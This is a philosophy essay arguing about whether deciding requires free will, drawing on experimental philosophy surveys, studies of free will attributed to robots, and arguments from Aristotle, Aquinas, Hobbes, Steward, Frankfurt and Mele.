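Nadelhoffer, Murray and Dykhuis argue in *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism* that many participants in such surveys misunderstand what they have read. In two preregistered studies, the researchers looked for three mistakes. The first is bypassing, the belief that determinism makes thoughts and wishes powerless. The second is fatalism, the belief that a determined event will happen no matter what. The third, which they call intrusion, is to bring chance back into the story and suppose that a person whose actions are determined might have done something else.

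They found that all three mistakes were common. The table gives the percentage of participants whose average answer to the relevant questions showed each mistake.

| Mistake | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts and wishes have no effect | 91% | 43% |
| Determined events happen no matter what | 90% | 67% |
| Determined people might still do otherwise | 57% | 71% |

Only about one participant in twenty failed a simple check on whether they had read the scenario properly, so checks of that kind miss most of the problem. The mistakes can also push judgements about free will in opposite directions, because people who think that wishes have no effect ascribe less free will to someone whose actions are determined, while people who put chance back into the story ascribe more. When the researchers tested people for all three mistakes, nearly half made all of them, although the three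 beliefs are inconsistent with one another. Nadelhoffer and colleagues conclude that surveys can't show whether ordinary thinking about free will is compatibilist or incompatibilist until they control for these misunderstandings.

The same problem affects the evidence about deciding. Rose and Nichols excluded anyone who failed either of two comprehension questions, one of which was whether prior events completely cause everything in the story's universe. This reduced the study with the French fries, the sum and the tree from 158 people to 95. But a fatalist could answer both questions correctly and still have a good reason to deny that John decides, because if John is going to have French fries whatever he thinks, his thinking doesn't settle anything. Such a participant might say that John decides once somebody explains that his order depends on what he wants.

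Rose and Nichols could reply that some people who say decisions have no effect aren't making a mistake, because they may only mean that there are no decisions. Nadelhoffer and colleagues tried to word their questions to exclude this interpretation, and still found the mistake in many participants. However, their results don't show that ordinary speakers would accept determined decisions if they understood determinism. When Murray and Nahmias added a statement to the description of Universe A that bypassing doesn't occur there, bypassing answers fell only from 66 to 49 per cent. The statement may have been too brief to remove the confusion, or many people may find it hard to conceive of a decision that is both determined and effective.

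### Choice and free will in robots

Other researchers have left determinism out and varied who or what does the choosing. Monroe, Dillon and Malle wanted to know whether people think of free will as something that comes from the soul or as a mental capacity for independent, intentional choice. According to Brown University (2014), 197 volunteers in their first experiment each considered one of five characters:

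- an ordinary human
- a human who could not use his thoughts to control his actions
- a cyborg with a human brain in a mechanical body
- an artificial intelligence in a human body
- an advanced robot

Monroe, Dillon and Malle concluded that people's concept of free will is psychological. Science 2.0's *Do you have a soul?* reports a further implication, that people could come to regard a sophisticated robot as having free will if they believed it was capable of independent, intentional choice. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) similarly suggest that people's judgements of an agent's immoral behaviour depend on the agent's capacity for choice, not on a general belief in free will.

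If this is right, the free will objection reverses the order of explanation. People who ascribe free will to a robot because they think it can choose are not using free will to test whether it can choose. And if "free will" just means a capacity for intentional choice, saying that a fly can't choose because it has no free will assumes its own conclusion, as it did on the modest conception of free will.

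In *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, Nahmias, Allen and Loveall examine whether people also connect free will with consciousness. They build on a 2015 study by Joshua Shepherd, in which participants read about a humanoid robot, Sal, that finds a wallet and either steals or returns it. Participants who were told that such robots are conscious tended to judge Sal free and responsible, while those who were told that they aren't tended not to. But Shepherd also told the first group that the robots consciously deliberate about what to do, and told the second group that they don't. Some participants may therefore have been responding to whether the robots deliberated rather than whether they had feelings.

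In their first study, Nahmias and colleagues surveyed 324 students about either humans or robots that behaved exactly like humans. One character, Ryan, stands in a shop with two kinds of cereal, puts one back after a minute and keeps the other. The students rated the robots as having less free will than the humans, though the robots' scores were near the middle of the scale. The scores did not detectably differ between robots that learned from experience and robots that came with all their knowledge programmed.

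In the second study, 278 students read about robots that either felt pain, saw colours and had emotions, or only appeared to. This time the descriptions didn't mention deliberation. Students who read about the conscious robots ascribed slightly more free will to them, but the result was only at the conventional threshold of statistical significance (p = 0.05). The two groups' ratings of the robots' ability to reason and reflect, which included whether they could plan and deliberate, did not detectably differ. This is weak evidence that people can think of deliberating and having free will as separate.

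We can't tell from these surveys whether people would say that a robot chose something but lacked free will. The students' free will score combined eight items, including whether the robots could make choices and whether they had the ability to do otherwise. A student who thought that Ryan had chosen his cereal without free will would have agreed with some items and disagreed with others, giving a middling score, but so would a student who had no idea what to think. To tell these students apart, researchers would need to report the answers about choosing and about free will separately. They would also need to ask about preferring. The surveys asked about deciding, choosing and free will, so they provide even less evidence about whether a neuron can prefer.

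### What if everyone agreed?

Suppose better surveys found that everyone who understood the questions denied that anything without free will could decide. Some philosophers would give this result a lot of weight. Nadelhoffer and colleagues quote Frank Jackson, who holds that the free will debate is about free action "according to our ordinary conception" and that our intuitions about possible cases reveal that conception. Someone who took the same approach to deciding would regard the unanimous answers as strong evidence that free will is part of the ordinary concept of deciding.

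But people can agree about something even if it isn't part of what a word means. Everyone might believe that whatever decides has a brain, and say so in a survey, even though "The Martian decided to leave, and it turned out to have no brain" is not a contradiction. Researchers would have to find out whether participants thought a decision without free will was inconceivable or just never happens. If participants thought it just never happens, they would be giving their opinion about which things have free will and which things decide, and they could be wrong about both.

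Even if everyone agreed on what the words mean, that might not settle how scientists should use them. Figdor writes that how people use terms doesn't determine how they should use them, and notes that "neuron" comes from a Greek word for plant fibres, which later covered all natural fibres. According to Smortchkova, Figdor's book is mainly a project to revise concepts, giving their scientific use priority over their common-sense use. Physicists revised the concept of an atom in this way. "Atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", but physicists kept the word after learning to split atoms, because they had discovered other things about atoms that mattered more than indivisibility.

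Biologists could drop free will from the meaning of "decide" for a similar reason, if they found that what flies do is like what people do in the most important respects. An objector could fairly reply that the biologists were now talking about something else, and that flies still don't decide in the ordinary sense. But the objector would be conceding that flies and people might share something important that the ordinary word leaves out, and we can't find out whether they do by surveying English speakers.

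## Does choosing require the power to do otherwise?

Philosophers who think choosing requires freedom have mostly argued from the nature of choosing rather than from how people talk about it. Their simplest argument is that someone who can do only one thing has nothing to choose. If "free will" means the power to do otherwise given the same past and laws of nature, this argument supports the claim that deciding requires free will. The argument is much older than neuroscience and came up in a long dispute about whether animals choose, with sheep, hounds and horses as the examples.

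### Sheep and hounds

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle holds that children and the lower animals act voluntarily but do not choose. An act is voluntary if it starts in the agent and the agent knows the circumstances. A dog that runs to its bowl acts voluntarily, but a man carried off by the wind does not. Choice is narrower, and Aristotle defines it as deliberate desire for things in our own power. A doctor takes it for granted that he will try to heal his patient, works out how, and as a result wants to use a particular treatment. Aristotle says that acts done on the spur of the moment are also voluntary but are not chosen.

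Aristotle says that nobody deliberates about what cannot be otherwise, such as the solstices or the sack of Troy. But our efforts make no difference to these things, and determinism doesn't imply that our efforts never make a difference. He also says that when a movement starts in a man, it is in his power to do it or not. This applies to voluntary acts in general, so it can't distinguish chosen acts from the rest. On his account, animals lack choice because they do not reason. Paul Carron, who translates Aristotle's word for choice as "rational choice or decision", argues that Aristotle even allows us to praise and blame animals for some of what they do. Aristotle therefore gives little support to the claim that flies can't choose because they have no free will, and more to the claim that they can't choose because they can't deliberate.

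Thomas Aquinas came closer to the free will condition in the thirteenth century. In the *Summa Theologiae* (in English at New Advent), he asks whether irrational animals choose, and begins with good reasons to think they do. A sheep eats one grass and refuses another. A hound following a stag comes to a crossroads, sniffs the first two roads, finds no scent, and takes the third without sniffing, as though it had reasoned by elimination.

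Aquinas says that choosing is taking one thing in preference to another, so there must be several things the chooser could take. He thinks nature has fixed an animal's appetite on one particular thing, and when the animal sees or smells that thing, it moves towards it as fire moves upwards. He grants that a sheep takes one grass in preference to another, but denies that this is choosing. He compares a hound's orderly behaviour to the flight of an arrow and the movement of a clock. The reasoning behind those movements belongs to the archer and the clockmaker, and he says the reasoning behind the hound's behaviour belongs to God.

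People are different because their reason can find something good, and something lacking, in almost anything. A woman considering a walk can dwell on the fresh air or the rain, so neither going nor staying compels her. The one exception is perfect happiness, which lacks nothing, so Aquinas holds that everyone wills it necessarily. In *Whether there is anything voluntary*, an article from the same work, he explains that we are masters of our actions because we can deliberate about them and our deliberation can go either way.

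This supports the free will condition with a reason that a doubter might accept, since a chooser plausibly needs options. Aquinas's reason for excluding animals is weaker. He claims that all creatures of one nature always act in the same way. If two hounds from the same litter take different roads, their shared nature doesn't make them both take the same one. But this wouldn't prove that either hound could have taken the other road given the same past and laws of nature, because its sense of smell and training may have left it only one option. Varied behaviour can therefore undermine Aquinas's evidence about animals without showing that they meet his condition.

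*Approaching Other Animals with Caution* argues that Aquinas's account lets animals choose and deliberate in an analogous way that doesn't involve reason. In *Whether there is free choice in beasts*, Aquinas considers an objection that goes further: animals seem to have free choice, because whatever moves itself is able to move or not to move. He rejected that conclusion, but a contemporary philosopher has defended a similar one.

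### Hobbes, Bramhall and the horse

In *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes describes deliberation as alternating appetites, aversions, hopes and fears about an action, which continue until the creature does it or thinks it impossible. He defines the will as the last appetite or aversion before the creature acts or refrains. Animals also alternate between wanting and fearing things, so Hobbes concludes that they deliberate and have wills. He rejects the traditional definition of the will as rational appetite because it would mean that nobody could act voluntarily against reason.

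Hobbes's main opponent on this subject was John Bramhall, the Bishop of Derry. The two men argued about a horse that stops when it sees a strange figure on the road, backs away, and then comes on again to avoid the spur. Hobbes asked what more a man does when he deliberates. Bramhall answered that the horse is only afraid, whereas a man who deliberates compares several means to an end. To deliberate, Bramhall argued, the horse would have to weigh the dangers of going on against those of staying, and consider whether a small risk was better than ingratitude to the master who fed it.

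Hobbes and Bramhall disagreed about whether a horse deliberates because they defined deliberation differently, and neither needed to know more about the horse to reach his answer. If deliberating is wanting and fearing by turns, any animal that hesitates between food and danger deliberates. If it is reasoning about means, the horse deliberates only if it reasons, and Bramhall was already sure that no animal does. He attributed even the skilful work of bees and spiders to instinct, and could have explained almost any clever behaviour the same way. Observing horses can't show which definition to accept, so anyone asking whether horses choose has to settle that first.

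Hobbes and Bramhall also disagreed about freedom. As Russell explains in *The Free Will Problem*, Bramhall distinguished free acts from merely voluntary ones. He held that children act voluntarily, but that a free act requires a "power of election", or rational choice, which requires the will to have power over itself. Hobbes thought that a man may be free to do what he wills, but that it is absurd to say he can also will what he wills. Hobbes also denied that there was a third possibility besides necessity and chance, while Bramhall held that many things begin without a necessary cause. Hobbes considered a man free if nothing hinders him from doing what he has a will to do, and he accepted that animals can be free in this way too.

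Bramhall had one argument that doesn't depend on how intelligent horses are. In *Hobbes and Bramhall on Liberty and Necessity* (1999), a modern edition of their exchange, he says that we may like what outside causes inevitably impose on us, but can't choose whether to undergo it. A conscript seems to be a good example, because he may be delighted when the army calls him up but hasn't chosen to join.

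However, the conscript would have ended up in the army even if he had hated the idea. Determinism does not put everyone in that position. If it is true, a volunteer still joins because she wants to, and she would have stayed at home if she had wanted that instead. Thinking otherwise is the bypassing mistake that Murray and Nahmias found among their participants. Bramhall could reply that the volunteer's wants also come from causes outside her control. That may well be true, but it is a different complaint from the one about the conscript, who failed to choose because his wants had no effect on whether he joined.

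### Helen Steward's argument

Some writers still use free will to separate people from animals. Słuszkiewicz (2024), in *Of Rats and Men I*, quotes a 2013 book by the philosopher Józef Bremer, according to which free decisions distinguish us from animals, whose instincts and reflexes govern them. Słuszkiewicz replies that this grossly oversimplifies what animals can do. The philosopher Helen Steward (2017), in *Action as Downward Causation*, would agree about the animals. But she also agrees with Bramhall that an agent needs more than one possibility, which makes her a particularly interesting defender of the free will condition. Her argument goes roughly like this:

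1. To act is to settle, at the time of acting, some questions about what will happen.
2. Nobody can settle at a given time what something has already settled before then.
3. If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature settled all such questions long before there were any agents.
4. Therefore, if determinism is true, nothing ever acts.

The questions are ordinary ones, such as where I will be in a minute and whether I will be eating. Steward counts acting one way when one could have acted another as a kind of choice, even if the agent doesn't think about it first. Her notion of choice therefore requires much less thought than Aristotle's or Bramhall's. But it requires an open future just as theirs do, since her argument implies that if determinism is true, nobody has ever decided anything.

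In *Do Animals Have Free Will?*, an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine, Steward uses a distinction from the medieval philosopher Duns Scotus to explain what an agent needs. Copper sulphate's power to dissolve in water is a one-way power, because it can't do anything else when the conditions are right. Something with a two-way power can either exercise it or refrain from exercising it in the same circumstances. For example, Steward can raise her arm now or leave it where it is. Only things with two-way powers are agents in her sense.

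Steward supports the first step by comparing animals with inanimate things. Potassium dropped into water darts about on the surface and catches fire. Its path may be hard to predict, but we don't suppose the potassium settles where it goes. When oxygen and water rust a piece of iron, we could equally well say that the iron acts on them, because none of the three is more active than the others. Steward believes we think of a cat differently. If its every movement followed inevitably from the past, the cat would be a mere machine, and its movements wouldn't be its own actions.

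Many philosophers would disagree, because they accept what Steward calls the Causal Theory of Action. On this theory, an action is a bodily movement caused by mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions, and those states can have causes of their own. Steward objects that this leaves out the agent. My desires are properties of me, so when they cause my arm to rise, that need not be the same as my raising it, and I seem to be only a place where events happen. A causal theorist could answer that I am still the one walking even though my walking consists largely of movements of my legs.

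Another old worry is about chance. Steward reports Laura Ekstrom as saying that if my reasons only make it likely that I will get up, it seems I must wait and see whether I do. Steward thinks this is a problem for causal theorists who allow chance to come between a mental state and a movement. On her own view, I settle whether I get up. But Hobbes would ask how this differs from my getting up by chance, and it is hard to answer him without repeating that I did it.

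Steward tries to explain how an agent could settle things without a soul that moves neurons. She appeals to downward causation, the influence of a whole on its own parts. In an example she borrows from the neuropsychologist Roger Sperry, a wheel rolls downhill and its shape helps determine where its molecules go. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim objects that the molecules and their arrangement could be the full cause of this motion. Steward replies that molecules don't arrange themselves into wheels, and that we can't explain how these molecules came to form one without mentioning a wheelwright who wanted a wheel.

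Living things control their parts much more thoroughly than wheels do. A swimmer coordinates her arms, legs and breathing largely by habit, but she also slows down to let someone pass, stops to greet a friend, and gets out if the fire alarm rings. Steward suggests that animals evolved this sort of discretion because instincts and habits could not prepare them for everything. This is a plausible account of what deciding is for, but it doesn't count against determinism. Steward herself says a boulder's shape can affect what happens to its molecules even if determinism is true. A compatibilist could say the same about the swimmer, whose flexible responses might each follow from what she saw, heard and wanted. The case against determinism therefore depends on the argument about settling.

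### Which living things have two-way powers?

Steward attributes two-way powers to dogs, horses, dolphins and many other animals. She accepts that they have instincts, and that laws about a dog's nature may determine that a healthy, hungry dog will eat a bowl of tempting food unless something frightens it. But she thinks the dog still settles which piece to eat first, how fast to eat, and whether to stop for a drink. Much of what animals do is less urgent than eating, and she finds it even harder to believe that the past has fixed, for example, exactly how long a cat will lie in the sun.

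Steward's most striking example is *Portia*, a jumping spider that hunts other spiders. The researchers Stim Wilcox and Robert Jackson watched one in an Australian rainforest try and fail to tempt another spider from the centre of its web. The *Portia* disappeared for about an hour, came out on a rock above the web, let itself down on a thread and swung in to eat its prey. Steward says instinct gave *Portia* the goal, but the spider settled how to reach it during the hunt. The behaviour suggests planning, but it doesn't by itself show that *Portia* could have taken another route given the same past and laws of nature, because a planner whose actions were determined might do the same thing.

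Steward argues that plants have only one-way powers because a green plant in the right conditions can't do anything but photosynthesise. This seems like an unfair test, since a cat can't help digesting food either, and nobody concludes that cats lack two-way powers. Biologists who write that plants decide usually have something like growth in mind, so it would be fairer to compare a root going round a stone with a cat going round a chair. Steward could argue that no plant coordinates its sub-systems with the discretion that a swimmer has, which would be a better reason for excluding plants and one that botanists could examine.

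Her main evidence that animals have two-way powers is that we naturally think they do. She calls it very unnatural to suppose that the exact motions a cat makes as it chews were settled at the dawn of time. But it feels just as strange to suppose this about the exact path of a falling leaf, and a leaf doesn't decide where to land. People's views about human decisions also vary, as Rose and Nichols found when they asked about John and his French fries.

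Steward's concession about the hungry dog also raises a difficulty. Suppose it is determined that the dog will eat, and only the details are open. Its eating is still an action, because the dog settles those details. But by Steward's own reasoning the dog can't settle whether to eat, so it apparently doesn't decide to eat. A scientist who reports that a fly decided to go left is describing its choice of direction, not the exact angle of its wings. To meet Steward's condition, the fly would need its direction to be open.

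Even so, Steward gives little support to the claim that flies can't decide because only people have free will. She reserves "full-blown free will" for powers such as choosing one's own values and how to live, which only humans seem to have. Acting and settling require only the power to do otherwise, and she leaves open how far down the scale of complexity that power extends. Whether a fly has it would depend partly on how much of its brain activity is due to chance, which biologists have begun to study. Single neurons seem less likely to have it, since Steward treats them as parts that the whole animal controls.

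### Jones and the idle device

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes how someone might act for his own reasons without being able to do otherwise. Black wants Jones to do something but would rather not interfere, so he waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Black sees that Jones is going to decide against it, he will make sure that Jones decides to do it. Jones decides to do it on his own, so Black does nothing.

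Suppose Jones is wondering whether to sell his house, and Black has secretly put a device in Jones's brain. If Jones were about to decide to keep the house, the device would make him decide to sell. Jones thinks about his bad knee and the steep stairs and decides to sell, so the device never switches on. He couldn't have decided to keep the house, but it seems clear that he decided to sell it, because he did what he would have done without the device.

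Frankfurt wanted to show that someone can be morally responsible without having been able to do otherwise. His argument seems at least as strong when applied to deciding, since we can accept that Jones made a decision without working out whether he deserves praise or blame for it. The case is meant to distinguish what a decision requires from what usually accompanies it. Jacob Andrews points out in a discussion of Aquinas that one can also agree that people genuinely choose between alternatives and still deny that acting freely requires alternatives.

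A defender of the free will condition could reply that Jones still has free will in general. The condition is about what kind of system Jones is, and being unable to decide otherwise once doesn't change that. But suppose Black installed the device when Jones was born, set it to guard every decision Jones would ever make, and by an enormous coincidence never needed it. Jones could then never have decided otherwise. It is hard to believe that a device that never did anything kept him from ever making a decision.

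Libertarians have answered that some alternative always remains. The device must have something to react to, perhaps a flicker of inclination to keep the house, and Jones could have shown that flicker. The philosopher John Martin Fischer objected that such a "flicker of freedom" is too slight to make anyone responsible. This objection has less force against Steward's condition, because a two-way power is a power to do something or refrain from doing it. If the device had taken over, it would have settled the matter, and the resulting event would arguably not have been Jones's decision. So Jones could decide to sell or not make that decision himself, even though he couldn't decide to keep the house.

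Robert Kane and David Widerker raised a further question about how the device detects what Jones is about to do. If some earlier sign guarantees his decision, the story assumes that the decision is determined, and it gives a libertarian who thinks determined decisions are impossible no reason to agree that Jones decides. If no earlier sign guarantees it, the device must wait until Jones has decided, and by then he could have decided to keep the house.

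In 1998 Alfred Mele and David Robb tried to avoid this problem with a device that doesn't have to predict anything. A process in the man's brain will produce the decision at a particular moment unless he makes the same decision by himself at that moment. His own deliberation is not determined, and it happens to reach the decision at exactly that moment. Philosophers still dispute whether two processes could be related in this way. But even if they could, it was still open whether the man would make the decision himself until he made it.

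Frankfurt's case therefore seems to show that deciding doesn't require the power to decide otherwise. This is a problem for anyone who argues that a creature that could only have gone left can't have decided to go left. But the case doesn't show that a decision could be determined. Someone who thinks a decision requires something to be undetermined can accept the story about Jones, as long as it wasn't inevitable that he would decide on his own.

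### What is it to settle something?

Compatibilists can also challenge Steward's argument more directly, by accepting that agents settle things but denying that this requires an open future. Suppose a jury debates the evidence and finds the defendant guilty. If determinism is true, the verdict followed from the laws of nature and the state of the world a million years ago. But the past led to the verdict only through the jurors' arguments, and if they had found the main witness less convincing, they would have acquitted. A compatibilist can say that the jury settled the matter because the verdict depended on how the jurors assessed the evidence.

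On this reading, the second step of Steward's argument is true in only some cases. A jury can't settle whether to convict if the judge has already dismissed the charges, or if someone has bribed the court clerk to announce a guilty verdict whatever the jury says, because the jury's arguments no longer make any difference. But the distant past didn't stop those arguments from making a difference in either of these ways. It "settled" the verdict only in the sense that the verdict followed from it and the laws of nature. The argument would then equivocate, using "settle" to mean control in the first step and this kind of consequence in the third.

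Steward would not accept this. She describes a deterministic world with William James's image of the "dull rattling off of a chain" that was forged ages ago. In her view, the jurors would only be links, and a link can't settle where the chain goes when earlier links have already fixed it. The compatibilist can reply that some links are agents who deliberate and others aren't, and that this difference matters a great deal to the defendant. They still disagree about whether an agent must begin something new, or whether it is enough that the outcome depends on the agent in the right way.

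I find the compatibilist reading more natural for most everyday decisions. When we ask who decided to close a school, we want to know whose judgement made the difference, and we would not withdraw the answer if physicists proved determinism the next day. This example isn't decisive, because Steward could reply that we would only be keeping a habit of speech. But it does mean that her first step needs more support than the observation that agents settle things, which both sides can accept.

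If settling a matter means controlling it by one's own reasons, then deciding still requires free will in the compatibilist sense. Animals may or may not meet this condition. Compatibilists also disagree about how much control free will requires. On a demanding account, such as the one Frankfurt proposed in 1971, a creature might settle a matter by its own reasons and still lack free will.

### A deterministic chess program

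Suppose a chess program searches a fixed number of moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches, and plays the move with the best score. It uses no random numbers, so it always plays the same move from the same position with the same settings. Aquinas would presumably compare it to a clock and credit its good moves to the programmer's reason. This explanation is less satisfying for the program than for a clock, because a program can find winning moves that its programmer would never have found.

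It is less clear whether the program deliberates by Hobbes's definition. Early in its search, it may rate a queen capture highest. A few moves deeper, it finds a trap and rates a quiet rook move highest instead. This resembles Hobbes's alternation of appetites, in which the last one leads to the action. But a high score may not be an appetite, since nothing in the description implies that the program wants to win. If it isn't, the program doesn't deliberate in Hobbes's sense.

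Steward thinks the program doesn't decide, because its code and the position leave it nothing to settle. She says that the only agents we know of at present are living ones, but she doesn't claim outright that agency requires life, so her objection isn't simply that the program isn't alive. Adding a detector that picked between the two best moves according to whether a radioactive atom decayed wouldn't help. The program could then have played a different move given the same past and laws, but Steward regards radioactive decay as an example of randomness in inanimate things, and the program itself would still not have settled which move to play. If determinism is true of everything, her argument also rules out decisions by the program's human opponent. One can't use it to show that only the human decides without first establishing that the human isn't determined.

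A compatibilist would say that determinism doesn't settle whether the program decided. The program compared the queen capture with the rook move and would have played the capture if it had not found the trap, so in this sense its move depended on its own search. Whether it decided would then depend on whether its scores amount to reasons of its own. Someone might deny that they do because the program has no beliefs or desires.

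We can also give the program a Frankfurt device. An operator wants it to play the rook move and is ready to substitute that move for any other, but the program finds the rook move itself, so the operator doesn't intervene. The operator's presence therefore doesn't affect whether the program decided on the move.

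## Can someone decide without having free will?

Steward and her critics ask whether deciding involves an open future. Another approach is to ask what free will involves. Philosophers usually try to explain free will in terms of desires, preferences and decisions. If they are right, it is hard to see how anything could need free will before it could desire, prefer or decide.

### What free will is made of

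In 1971, two years after his story about Black and Jones, Frankfurt published *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. A smoker who wants a cigarette has what he calls a first-order desire, a desire to do something. If she also wishes she didn't want it, she has a second-order desire, a desire about her own desires. If she wants her desire to stay healthy to be the one that moves her to act, she has a second-order volition. Roughly, Frankfurt thinks she has free will if she can make sure she acts on the desires she wants to act on. Greenspan points out that this complements Frankfurt's earlier argument that responsibility doesn't require alternatives.

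Frankfurt calls a creature with no second-order volitions a wanton, and he contrasts two drug addicts to show what it lacks. One addict hates his addiction and wants his desire to stay clean to win, but the craving is too strong. The other is a wanton and doesn't care which of his desires wins. Neither has free will, because the unwilling addict can't get the will he wants and the wanton has no wishes about his will. But Frankfurt allows that a wanton may reason and deliberate about how to get what he wants. If the wanton addict compares an expensive dealer nearby with a cheaper one across town and then takes the bus to the cheaper one, it seems natural to say that he decided to do so.

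Aristotle's doctor deliberates only about means, yet Aristotle counts what he does as choosing. This weakens the objection that the wanton doesn't really decide because he only works out the means to an end, not what to pursue. A better objection is that Frankfurt has set the standard for free will too high. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Frankfurt II* objects that he seems merely to stipulate that an adult without second-order volitions isn't a person, and one could say something similar about his account of free will. If free will is only control by one's own reasons, the wanton on the bus may well have it.

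In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that people are responsible for an action only if it comes from a process of their own that responds suitably to reasons. The process must be able to recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, including some moral ones, and to turn reasons into choices and then into behaviour. A woman's drive to a concert probably meets this standard if she would have stayed at home had her son been ill, or had she promised to help a neighbour move house. Fischer and Ravizza call this guidance control, and they don't think it requires the power to do otherwise. They present it as the control that responsibility requires, while other compatibilists treat responsiveness to reasons as a large part of free will.

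Nahmias and colleagues add feelings to the requirements for free will. They argue that nothing can matter to an agent that can't feel, so a robot without feelings would lack free will even if it evaluated its options and reasoned much as we do. They write that such a robot wouldn't really care what decisions it made, which suggests that it would still make decisions.

All these theories explain free will partly in terms of choosing, or of the wants and reasoning that lead to a choice, so it would be circular to explain choosing in terms of free will. This doesn't show that anyone can choose without having free will, because free will might come automatically with choosing. For comparison, when an odd number of people vote in an election with two candidates, their votes explain why one candidate has a majority, but they can't all vote without giving someone a majority. On these theories, though,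 free will doesn't come automatically with choosing, because each theory also requires something that a chooser may lack. The wanton has no second-order volitions, the robot has no feelings, and someone might turn reasons into choices while being unable to recognise any moral reasons.

This argument will persuade only people who accept a theory of this type. Steward does not, because she thinks an agent needs a two-way power to act at all, so a theory that starts with decisions has already assumed one. But other incompatibilists can define choosing without mentioning freedom. *Free Will Lexicon*, by Haggard, Mele and colleagues, is a guide to terms for researchers applying for grants, and one of its four authors, Timothy O'Connor, is a libertarian. It defines a choice as an act of selecting or settling on a course of action, and free will as the ability to act freely. It reports that incompatibilists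 require an open future for free action, but it doesn't make this a requirement for choice. It also describes a kind of control that people have over a decision only if they could have decided or acted otherwise at the time. On this usage, someone could make a decision without that control.

### If nobody has free will

Caruso (2020), in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, describes getting dressed one morning. He considered the weather, whom he might see and what looked best, and he decided on an outfit. All the while he believed that causes beyond his control determined what he would do. Caruso is a free will sceptic. So is the philosopher Derk Pereboom, who denies that humans have the sort of free will that *Precis of Derk Perebooms Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* calls "required for basic desert moral responsibility", meaning the kind of responsibility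 that makes people deserve blame or praise just for what they did. Neither concludes that people never decide anything. But if we combine their scepticism with the free will condition, that conclusion follows:

1. Nothing can decide unless it has free will.
2. Humans do not have free will.
3. Therefore, no human has ever decided anything.

Someone could use this as a reductio, an argument that refutes a claim by deriving something absurd from it. It is hard to believe that Caruso didn't decide what to wear. But this conclusion follows from two premises, and its absurdity doesn't show which one to reject. A libertarian will reject the second. She thinks humans have free will, so she can accept the free will condition and still hold that people decide. Similarly, if Earth had no oxygen, no candle would ever have burned in an ordinary room. This is no objection to the claim that candles need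 oxygen, because Earth has plenty of it.

The argument does show that three claims can't all be true: that deciding requires free will, that humans lack free will, and that humans decide. This matters even to people who aren't sceptics. If deciding requires free will, the probability that people decide can't be higher than the probability that they have free will:

P(people decide) ≤ P(people have free will)

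A student who thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that humans have free will, and who accepts that deciding requires free will, should be at most 70 per cent confident that anyone has ever decided what to have for lunch. Most people who are unsure about free will are much more confident than that that people make such decisions, which gives them a good reason to doubt that deciding requires free will. A libertarian who is certain that people have free will doesn't have this reason.

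A libertarian could also reverse the argument and reject scepticism about free will on the grounds that people obviously decide things and deciding requires free will. As it stands, this begs the question against Pereboom, who has no reason to accept that deciding requires free will unless the libertarian gives him one.

The reductio also depends on which kind of free will deciding is supposed to require. Pereboom doubts only that people have the kind needed to deserve praise or blame. If deciding requires no more than control by one's own reasons, his scepticism doesn't imply that nobody decides. The reductio therefore works best against someone who says that a fly can't decide because it lacks the free will that blame requires.

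### Deciding as forming an intention

If free will is necessary for deciding, we might expect it to appear in a careful account of deciding. Mele (2018), in *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism*, gives one of the best-known accounts. He says that deciding to do something is a momentary mental action of forming an intention to do it. Deliberation usually takes longer, and someone might deliberate about a job offer for a week without ever deciding. A decision can be about what to do immediately, such as answering a knock at the door, or later, such as writing a blurb for a friend's book tomorrow.

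Mele thinks we make these decisions only in response to uncertainty about what to do. When he arrived at his office one morning, he unlocked the door intentionally, but he didn't decide to unlock it, because he was never in doubt about what to do. Uncertainty is a state of mind and not just a lack of certainty, since, as Mele has pointed out elsewhere, rocks are neither certain nor uncertain about anything.

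Free will does not appear in this account. Mele also treats freedom as a further property that a decision may or may not have, as his discussion of Benjamin Libet's work shows. Libet, a neuroscientist, asked people to flex their right wrists whenever they wished. He found that brain activity began to build up about a third of a second before the moment when they said they became aware of an intention or urge to flex. Mele reconstructs a sceptical argument from this: the decisions in the experiment were unconscious, so probably all decisions are unconscious, and since only a conscious decision can be free, probably no decisions are free. He rejects the argument, partly because picking a moment to flex a wrist is so unlike deciding whether to cheat on one's taxes. But even someone who accepted every step would conclude only that people make unfree decisions.

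Deciding might still require free will if Mele is right that deciding is an action and Steward is right that nothing can act in a deterministic world. On Richard Holton's rival account, as summarised on PhilArchive, a choice is an action that one's prior beliefs and desires don't determine. But this doesn't by itself require indeterminism either, because something else might determine the choice. For example, a diner who can't choose between two soups might order the one she happened to look at last.

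Experiments also suggest that Mele's account doesn't quite match ordinary usage. In *Deciding Without Intending*, Nolte, Buckwalter and colleagues (2020) gave participants a story about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme, although he knows that it will increase carbon dioxide emissions and would rather it didn't. In one experiment, 106 people selected every description of the chairman that they thought applied, and 46 per cent selected that he decided to increase emissions but not that he intended to. In another, participants chose between saying that he decided to cause the damage and that he decided to start the programme and knew it would cause damage. Most chose the second, and the gap between deciding and intending disappeared. The evidence is therefore mixed, and it doesn't bear much on free will, because everyone can agree that the chairman intended to start the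 programme.

Mele's account is still demanding. According to *Deciding as Intentional Action*, he thinks a decision is intentional partly because of an earlier intention to decide what to do. To meet this standard, a fly would have to be unsure which way to go, intend to settle the matter, and then form an intention to go left. A fly that always turns towards the same smell would be more like Mele at his office door. A biologist could therefore use Mele's account to argue that flies don't decide, without considering whether they have free will.

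### Must a decider believe that its options are open?

Someone who gives up the free will condition may still hold that a decider must believe its options are open, or at least act as if they were. This condition is much weaker, because a person in a deterministic universe could meet it by being wrong about her options. *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis* describes the idea that rational deliberation presupposes a belief in freedom as a rare point of agreement in the free will debate, although philosophers disagree about what that belief is.

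Peter van Inwagen, a libertarian, argues that a determinist who deliberates must have inconsistent beliefs. He says that someone who deliberates about whether to do A or B shows by his behaviour that he believes he can do A and believes he can do B. But determinism implies that only one of these is possible, given the past and the laws of nature. *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives* (Kapitan, 1986) quotes van Inwagen's conclusion that anyone who rejects free will is condemned to "a life of perpetual logical inconsistency".

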